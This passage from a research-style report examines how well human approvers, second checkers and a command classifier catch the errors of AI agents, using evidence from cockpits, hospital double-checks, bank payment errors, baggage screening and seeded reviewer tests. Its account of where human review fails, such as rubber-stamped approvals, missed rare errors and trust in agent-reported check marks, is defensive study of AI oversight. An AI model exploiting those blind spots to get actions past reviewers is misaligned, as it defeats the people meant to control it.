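or about 953 commands. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, when independence would have given 1.5.

The overlap is clearer among the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers blocked 13.6% of all commands but only 6 of these 116, or about 5%. If their decisions were independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. Yang and Park's formula gives *a* ≈ 0.62, which is stronger than the handbook's "high" level. But because this estimate is based on only six blocked commands, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.85.

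The testers were answering ordinary permission prompts, so they were probably not copying the classifier. More likely, their misses and the classifier's had a common cause, such as commands whose danger is hard to recognize from their text. In everyday use, the classifier could also influence people directly, because someone who knows it has already allowed a command has less reason to look for a problem. That person might catch even fewer than 5% of the classifier's misses.

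Two approvers who each had the testers' 13.6% catch rate would achieve much less. Even if their misses were independent, they would stop only about 25% of the dangerous commands (1 − 0.864²).

These combined rates assume that either checker can stop a command alone. They would be much lower if a person could overrule the classifier. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they had made the final decision on every block and answered as they did in the experiment, the two checks together would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.0%. A warning from the classifier might well make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test this. Claude Code usually looks for a safer route after a block, but it sometimes asks the user to approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval.

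## Dual control in cockpits, hospitals and banks

Flight crews, hospitals and banks relied on two-person checks long before anyone used AI agents, so there is a record of how such checks work in practice. Staff have sometimes skipped the second check, or the second person has adopted the first person's answer. Sometimes two people have both looked carefully and made the same mistake. Second checks have also caught errors that one person missed.

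### Two people and a cockpit computer

Airliners usually have two pilots, partly so that each can notice what the other misses. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tests whether a second person also protects against automation bias. It uses the flight task described earlier, in which a computer announces events and recommends responses. Skitka's report to NASA also covers this experiment.

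Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students to watch the instruments. Over four flights, the computer failed to announce six events and made six recommendations that conflicted with the instruments. As before, the students knew that only the instruments were always right.

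The pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. Averaged across all crews, participants missed 1.85 of six events and followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations (about 54%). If two partners erred independently and either could have stopped the mistake, a pair would have followed only about 29% of the wrong recommendations (0.54²), or 1.8 of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement that big, though it could have missed a smaller one.

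Every crew had a second person told to monitor, so in that sense they followed the procedure. But the partners shared one display and received the same advice from the computer, so they did not judge independently. Skitka doesn't report how often the co-pilots looked at the instruments. Some may have been busy with their arithmetic, and others may have noticed a problem without speaking up.

Showing half of the crews the word "Verify" beside every recommendation made no significant difference, and neither did training a third of the crews that they must check each one. Crews of students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

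In a parallel NASA study, crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias. That study included no pilots working alone, so it doesn't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Double-checks on children's wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses independently. The first nurse was not supposed to mention the drug or the amount, so that the second would have to work from the patient's chart and the prepared medicine.

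| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after the first nurse had shared information | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses therefore complied 93.5% of the time with the rule that two people must check, but only 1% of the time with the rule that they must check independently. They did so even though the policy described each nurse's role step by step and included a flow chart. A record that a second nurse had confirmed the dose would look the same for the first two rows of the table.

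A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's chart without knowing how the nurses had checked the dose. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These figures include minor departures from the hospital's rules, and one dose could involve several errors. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers estimated that a double-check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 35% to an increase of 21%.

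This result doesn't show that double-checks are useless, because the comparison group was small and nurses may have skipped the check when they had good reason to think a dose was safe. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether the procedure would have worked if the nurses had followed it.

Double-checks looked more useful when nurses chose to ask for them. For another 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to request a second check, and they did so for 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so even a check with shared information may help when the first nurse has a particular doubt. Alternatively, the nurses who asked may have been more careful to begin with.

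Other hospitals have similar difficulties. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found that nurses carried out required double-checks between 52% and 97% of the time. Only three of the studies were good quality, and the review found too little evidence that a double-check prevents more errors than a single check. According to a summary by NursingCenter (2019), only three of the 13 studies distinguished independent checks from those where the second person already knew the first person's answer.

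*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why nurses skip or weaken the check. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Some nurses also saw little need for the check when they thought the risk was low. Zhao and colleagues point out that many studies measure compliance by whether a second check was documented, which doesn't establish that the second nurse thought independently.

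Simulations show more closely what happens during a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise on giving opioids safely, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the incorrect step and passed it.

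### Evidence in favor of a second check

Researchers can plant errors to measure how much a second nurse improves detection. In a randomized trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations, sometimes checking medicines alone and sometimes double-checking them independently. In total, they had 640 opportunities to detect an error. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would catch if each caught errors as often as a nurse working alone and their misses were independent.

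| Nurses | One nurse | Independent double-check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, adding a second nurse gave only about half the gain expected if the two checks had been independent. Experienced nurses came close to that gain. Less experienced nurses did slightly worse with a double-check than alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

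Part of the shortfall came from reduced effort. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Keeping the answers separate didn't make the nurses work as if they were alone, because each still knew somebody else would check.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation study, also found that double-checks increased error detection. For one planted error, 7 of 21 pairs in the double-check group noticed it, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference, and two thirds of the double-check pairs still missed the error.

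Some evidence from real wards also favors double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. That 29% reduction amounts to one error prevented in about 1,160 doses, and the researchers who ran the trial doubted that it mattered clinically. If each check took 6.4 minutes, the average in Sydney, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of the second nurses' time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the error is.

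The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, draws a more favorable conclusion from the mixed evidence. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* agrees with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent double-checks for selected uses. This is reasonable for very dangerous drugs, where even a modest improvement could save lives, but it gives less support to a rule that two people must check everything.

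A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units offers only weak evidence for double-checking all drugs rather than just high-risk ones. *Medical error in neonatal units* found that units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked the preparation of all drugs. But units with no double-check did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs. If the checks explained the difference, the units without any should have done worst. Differences in how units notice and report errors could explain the pattern instead.

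### The Revlon payment

Citibank managed a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, mostly its own money, in effect repaying the whole loan years early.

In a February 2021 judgment, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in New York explained how this happened. The bank's loan software required staff to enter the interest payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to fill in three fields to redirect it to an internal account, but they filled in only one.

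Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. One contractor in India entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave final approval. All three thought that the single field was enough. The manager approved the transaction believing that the principal was going to the internal account. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't state how much. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning gave no sign of a mistake.

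The staff followed the approval procedure completely. All three approvers could have looked before they clicked, because anyone who checked the one field and didn't know about the other two would have found exactly what they expected. They all misunderstood the software in the same way, and a fourth approver with the same understanding would probably have approved the payment too.

Binding would not have helped. The software carried out the transaction as the staff had entered and approved it, so a hash of the entry would have matched. The staff needed a screen that showed the total about to leave the bank. An approver who expected $7.8 million would have had a good chance of noticing $900 million.

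The bank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) recounts that Furman ruled in their favor because Revlon owed them the money and they had no notice of a mistake. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to believe that such a sophisticated bank had sent so much by accident. The lenders had inferred from the bank's reputation that somebody must have intended the payment.

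An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It accepted that the lenders had some reason to think the payment was genuine, since each had received exactly what it was owed, but it also found warning signs. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December.

### The $81 trillion entry

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a much larger mistake in April 2024, but this time it recovered within hours. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) gives the *Financial Times*'s account. Four payments totaling $280, intended for a customer's account in Brazil, had triggered a check for sanctions violations. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely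 used backup screen.

The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. The bank processed the entry at the start of the next business day and credited the customer's account with $81 trillion.

Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours after that. No money left Citigroup, because the entry only moved an amount between two internal ledgers. The bank said its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

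The approval procedure failed even though the first two employees carried out the required steps. It isn't known how carefully the second one looked, or whether the first had said what the amount should be. The third employee caught the error, so an added check can work even after two people have missed a mistake.

The first two employees handled the payment on an awkward screen, while the third saw its effect on the bank's balances. A mistake that is easy to miss among zeros in a form can be obvious in a total. Because the third check used different evidence, it had little dependence on the first two.

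It also came after the entry had taken effect, so it was not a third approval. It prevented a loss only because the bank could still reverse the entry. Another Citigroup error that month was also caught only after it had taken effect. According to The Washington Times (2025), an employee pasted an account number into the amount field and credited about $6 billion to a customer, and the bank found the mistake on the next business day. The Revlon payment shows what can happen when the money has already left the bank.

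These incidents can't show how often approvers catch errors. An approver who notices a misplaced zero and refuses a payment rarely makes the news, so the public record consists mainly of failures. An internal Citigroup report counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, but it didn't include the number of errors that second approvers stopped. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comparable figures for the industry.

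### Why the second person adds less than expected

When several people share a task, each may feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A related effect is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Someone who knows that a colleague will also check a payment may read it less carefully without meaning to.

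*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured this effect in people who supervised an automated system alone or with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team checked the automation less often and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, they found no more failures than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

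People can also hand over responsibility to a machine. In the single-person flight experiment, students who later said that the computer had let them offload responsibility tended to have made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and because Skitka asked them afterwards, students who had relied on the computer may have described their attitude to match what they had done.

Trust in the first checker has a similar effect, but the effect depends on what the second person can see. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, a task modeled on breast cancer screening. In the first, neither member of a pair saw the other's results. The pairs showed no sign of loafing and found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms.

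In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first inspector's marks. Second inspectors spent significantly less time on the images than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The second check was still useful, because pairs found more targets than individuals.

How much people rely on a colleague also depends on how good the colleague seems, so an excellent first checker may get the least attentive second checker. Cymek describes an earlier document-checking experiment in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first checker, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that their colleague was very experienced, although the colleague had found only 66% of the defects. These participants did as well as the others, perhaps because they could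 see the colleague's mistakes.

Differences in rank can also weaken dual control. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. A trainee in an accounts department may similarly hesitate to question the finance director's approval when asked to countersign it.

Shared information can lead two attentive people to the same wrong answer, as in the Revlon payment. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who worked together. Independent checking alone would not have helped at Citibank, because all three approvers already believed that one field was enough.

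### How closely these settings resemble agent approvals

The flight experiment resembles the review of an agent's actions because in both, a machine makes recommendations and people are supposed to catch its errors. But in the experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the pilot had to steer all the time. An approval gate can hold a payment for days, so a clerk who misses a wrong account number usually can't blame the software for moving on too soon, though a clerk with a long queue may still feel rushed.

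On a hospital ward, one nurse usually prepares the dose and another checks it, and both know how to do the whole task. A second approver at a company may lack that knowledge. Someone in accounts can compare an invoice with a purchase order but may be unable to judge a command that changes a database. Bad requests in a working agent pipeline are also likely to be much rarer than errors were on the Sydney wards. Cymek notes that people are more likely to miss rare targets, so two reviewers of a reliable agent could both do worse than the nurses.

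A clerk approving an agent's action usually has less independence than a nurse double-checking a colleague's work. The nurse in Sydney who heard the name of the drug before checking it had lost some independence, but at most approval gates the clerk sees the agent's complete proposal from the start. If the screen also marks the account number as verified by the agent, the clerk has a reason to trust the agent as a first checker. Gizmodo reports an experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects after hearing that a competent robot had already checked the boards. The typed account-number check described earlier would be more independent if the clerk typed the digits before seeing the agent's version.

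The bank cases are the closest match to the accounts pipeline, since people approved payments on a screen and the software carried them out. But both began with manual entries in unusual situations. An agent probably wouldn't forget to delete 15 zeros from a form, but it might make the same plausible mistake in hundreds of payments. The second approver would then see many consistent requests, and none would stand out.

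Whether a careful second check is feasible depends on volume. At 6.4 minutes each, checking the 2,395 payments that Coupa's agent prepared in five weeks would take about 255 hours, a little more than one full-time employee could do in that time. A company moving $20 million might consider that affordable. At the same pace, checking 50 permission prompts from a coding agent would take more than five hours, so few developers would wait for a second person to do it.

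## Review rules and reviewer tests as evidence of judgment

A company that can't spare a second approver can try to get more careful work from the first. Researchers have proposed requiring the approver to record a judgment before seeing the agent's proposal, give a reason, spend a minimum time on the review, or make fewer but larger decisions. Engineers can prove that nobody skips the required step, but experiments on whether it helps people catch errors have had mixed results.

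### Deciding before seeing the agent's proposal

Such rules are cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to work through a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these functions on people getting advice from an AI system.

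Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table covers the meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

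| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Over all meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). Their users probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, which at an approval gate would mean more false refusals. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best. People also tended to do better against wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that lets its clerks choose may end up with a less effective design.

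At an approval gate, the software can hide the agent's draft until the clerk has made an entry. This is a safety property of the same form as prior approval:

¬show draft W record judgment.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for supervising AI systems that write and test software, treats an approval as valid only if the reviewer records their own answer before seeing the machine's. Under this rule, the clerk would read the furniture invoice and the purchase order, then enter the amount and the account number before seeing the agent's proposal to pay $4,200. The paper suggests tracking how many decisions have an answer recorded first and how often that answer differs from the machine's.

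The drawback is that the clerk repeats much of the agent's work. If the clerk only had to enter "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the draft, they would have nothing to judge yet. A company might therefore use the full procedure only for large payments. Ghanem likewise reserves individual approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

### Reasons and questions

Software can easily require a written reason. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a contract that blocks an agent's action if its record lacks any required field, including the reason. The contract also blocks the action if the reviewer lacks the right role, has too many requests waiting or can't answer before the deadline. The action then waits or stops, and the software never approves it by default. These conditions give a reviewer the opportunity to think. Zabolotnii tested the rules on constructed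 cases and did not study how reviewers behave under them.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions improves people's judgment. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five workplace writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

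The group that looked for assumptions judged the work most accurately and accepted flawed work least often. But it was significantly better only than the "what if" group, and none of the three versions, including the one that combined both exercises, significantly beat the control. The paper still recommends questions about assumptions. One reason to doubt this recommendation is that, after the paper adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment were 55% lower with these questions than with none.

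Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group that was asked them accepted flawed work most often. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers' opinions to find out which questions work.

### Minimum review times

Keeping "Approve" inactive for thirty seconds on each of the 2,395 payments that Coupa's agent prepared would add only about 20 hours of waiting in total. The rule prevents approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request.

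The evidence that waiting improves judgment is weaker. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants waited before the suggestion appeared and could form their own view first, but a clerk waiting for a button to become active can see the agent's proposal the whole time. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, are also discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets. Six failed, including one that forced people to answer more slowly.

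### Finding errors faster

A better display might let the clerk achieve more in the same time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. The new screen listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marking each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X and linking to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four results with the old screen and four with the new. Half of the results were wrong.

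Overall accuracy was 73% with the old screen and 77% with the new one. The detailed figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results (54%) with each screen. The small gain came from participants rejecting two correct results with the old screen and none with the new one.

When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 before. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new screen that the wrong result was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

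The check marks may explain the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a green mark. In an earlier part of the study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A clerk could make the same mistake if a payment screen showed "Supplier verified" in green because the agent reported verifying the supplier.

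### Fewer but larger decisions

Asking less often could leave the clerk more attention for each decision. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of confirmations as an optimization problem. Frequent checks take time, but a late check may reveal an early mistake that forces the agent to redo everything after it. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35% (0.9¹⁰).

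For each possible checkpoint, their model adds up the expected time:

time to check + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (time to find, correct and redo from step *m*) + expected time for the rest of the task.

It works backward from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total. In an experiment with 48 participants and tasks of 8 to 16 steps, this schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but late mistakes took slightly longer to deal with than under the single check.

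This is weak support for asking less often. The experiment compared the new schedule with a single check at the end, so people had to check more often under the new schedule, and no group had to confirm every step. The model also minimizes time and assumes that a check always reveals whether something has gone wrong, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. And an agent can't redo a payment that has reached a forger the way it can redo a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

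Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. For the accounts department, this could be a day's payments to one supplier. A clerk who sees them side by side may notice that two invoices have the same number. An engineer can prove that no batch goes out without an approval tied to its exact contents. But a clerk who reads only the first few lines and the total can still release the whole batch with one click.

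Ghanem proposes a different way to reduce the number of decisions. An accountable person sets limits in advance, the agent acts freely within them, and someone audits a sample of its actions afterwards. Ghanem argues that this catches more than approving many individual actions, but doesn't test this. The approach depends on being able to undo mistakes, so it suits a temporary block on a suspicious login better than a bank transfer.

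### How a required act becomes routine

Suppose the company starts requiring a written reason for each approval on Monday. The clerk compares the first invoice with the purchase order and writes, "Amount and account match, delivery confirmed by warehouse." The next thirty invoices are also fine, so the clerk copies the sentence. By Friday the clerk pastes it before opening the invoice. The software has accepted every entry and nothing bad has happened, so the clerk has had no reason to stop.

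The other rules can decay in the same way.

| Required act | What the software can check | How a clerk can comply without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment first | An entry exists before the draft appears | Copy the amount and account number from the invoice |
| Give a reason | The field contains text | Paste the same sentence |
| Wait thirty seconds | The time has passed | Answer email until the button becomes active |
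| Review a batch | The approval covers these exact payments | Look only at the total |

Short experiments can't show how quickly this happens to a clerk who would follow the rule for months. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took an average of 15 minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues' took about an hour.

Even reviewers who are trying can take the right steps without learning what they need to know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, which would have satisfied a rule requiring them to run the tests, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on all the tasks, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

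Companies can check their records for signs that review has become routine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people know they are judged by it. For example, a clerk who learns that the company tracks review times can leave the window open longer.

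Ghanem proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong, and concludes that someone who never overrules a machine with a nonzero error rate isn't reviewing. The comparison needs many decisions, because a careful reviewer may go a long time without getting a bad request.

### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of them. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect in searches of mammograms and baggage scans and in searches for road hazards, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

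One explanation is that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner. They may also become less willing to call a doubtful object a target, or look less often at the features that would identify one.

Comparing an invoice with a purchase order is different from finding a shape in a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if something similar happens at approval gates, many experiments overstate how well reviewers perform. Half of the requests in the approval-screen study were unsafe, which is 500 times the rate in a pipeline where 0.1% of requests are unsafe.

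Batching would give the clerk a reason to refuse a larger share of decisions. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, about 16% of 171-payment batches, the size in Coupa's pipeline, would contain at least one bad payment (1 − 0.999¹⁷¹). But the clerk would still have to find one bad payment among 171, so batching might not improve the catch rate.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have the same problem, because real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags. Many use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a weapon or explosive into the picture of a real bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records the answer and tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must take further training and pass a test before returning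 to work.

Screeners at a European airport found 88% of the fake threats projected onto X-ray images of baggage (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Giving clerks the same kind of test would measure their catch rate directly, since the company would know which requests are bad.

Tests can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms.

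The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained a T, the students became better at finding the T but no better at finding the O. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked at about as many objects as before but looked first at those resembling the target that appeared most often in the tests, which may explain the difference. A company that tests its clerks only with wrong account numbers might therefore teach them to check little besides account numbers.

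A fourth experiment indicated that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was not the cause. If so, the improvement may disappear when the tests stop. It also may not exceed what other methods achieve, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than double screening.

### Seeded tests for reviewers of AI agents

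Several papers from 2026 propose testing the people who oversee AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues would plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one could get a break, a different task or retraining. Ghanem would track each reviewer's catch rate on planted faults over time and test whether reviewers can still do the task without the machine's help. In *VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a company should validate human review as part of the workflow instead of assuming it makes the workflow safe.

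A seeded payment must never reach the bank, even if the clerk approves it. This is another safety property, so an engineer can prove it for every trace. Anthropic avoided the danger in its test by changing only the displayed text. In a pipeline with binding, the software has to mark the payment as a test, hide that mark from the clerk, and discard the approval.

The process model can also include the test result as a condition. An engineer can then prove that no approval counts unless the clerk who gave it has passed the required tests within the last 90 days. The proof would still cover only the steps, but one of them would depend on evidence about the clerk's judgment.

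### Combining the proof with the catch rate

Suppose engineers have proved coverage and binding, and a refusal always stops the payment. A harmful action can then go ahead only if the clerk approves it. For *n* requests, a harmful share *b* and a catch rate *c*, the expected number of harmful actions is

*n* × *b* × (1 − *c*).

With 10,000 requests and *b* = 0.1%, ten requests are harmful on average. The table shows how many of these get through, with and without a gap in coverage that lets one in ten harmful requests bypass the clerk.

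| Catch rate | Harmful actions with coverage | Harmful actions if 10% bypass the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | 8.64 | 8.78 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 1.45 |

Closing the gap prevents 0.14 harmful actions with the weaker reviewer and 0.95 with the better one, for whom the bypass would nearly triple the harm. A proof of coverage is therefore more valuable to a company with good reviewers.

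With an expected 0.5 harmful actions among the 10,000 requests, there is still a 39% chance of at least one if the requests are independent. The formula also leaves out false refusals. A clerk who refuses 4% of good requests would block about 400 of them.

### What 59 tests without a miss establish

To claim a catch rate of 95%, the company needs enough tests. Suppose a clerk's true rate is exactly 95% and each test is independent. The chance of catching all of *k* seeded requests is 0.95ᵏ. For 58 tests this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is

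0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

If the company credits a clerk with a catch rate of at least 95% only after 59 catches out of 59, a clerk whose true rate is lower has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly credited. A perfect score supports a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 29 tests without a miss support a rate of at least 90%, and 299 support at least 99%.

The company has to fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps testing until a clerk catches 59 in a row, even a mediocre clerk will eventually pass. Even a clerk with a true catch rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. A more forgiving plan that supports the same claim uses 93 tests and allows one miss.

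With 95% confidence, the company can now say that the expected number of harmful actions is at most 0.5 per 10,000 requests if *b* is at most 0.1%. If *b* is actually 0.3%, that limit rises to 1.5. The seeded tests don't measure *b*, so someone has to estimate it, for example by investigating a random sample of requests much more thoroughly than the clerk can.

### How the estimate can fail

The calculation uses the catch rate on tests in place of the catch rate on real requests. Suppose all the tests contain wrong amounts or account numbers, and the clerk catches 95% of these. They make up 70% of the real bad payments. The other 30% are for furniture that never arrived, and the clerk catches only 20% of those. The true catch rate is then

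0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%,

and 2.75 harmful payments get through instead of 0.5.

Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the tests are a fair guide to how often the reviewer misses the machine's errors. Here the clerk misses 27.5% of real bad payments and 5% of seeded ones, so the ratio is 5.5. To calculate the ratio, the company needs a collection of real bad payments, including ones its clerks approved. That collection will grow slowly where bad payments are rare.

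The clerk also has to be as attentive between tests as during them. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Suppose a clerk catches 99% of bad payments in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, and the company tests only in the morning. The clerk has a good chance of passing, but if equal numbers of requests arrive in each half of the day, the true rate is 89.5%. Testing at random times would avoid this error, but the clerk's attention could still change over longer periods. At one test per working day, 59 tests take about three months, and the result describes the average over that time.

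Testing may help keep the clerk alert. With one test per 200 requests and one real bad payment per 1,000, five of every six bad payments the clerk sees are tests. If Becker and colleagues are right that tests work by making targets seem more common, a company that tests its clerks once and then stops can't assume the rate it measured will last.

Reviewers may know that tests exist, as airport screeners do, but they must not be able to recognize a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threat images. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34% looked artificial in some specific way or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those on bags.

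If a clerk could recognize 34% of the seeded payments as tests, about 20 of the 59 would not show how well the clerk reviews ordinary payments. The remaining 39 catches would support a catch rate of only 92.6%. The clerk might recognize a test payment by an out-of-sequence invoice number or an unfamiliar supplier. The company's past errors would look more realistic, unless the clerk remembers them.

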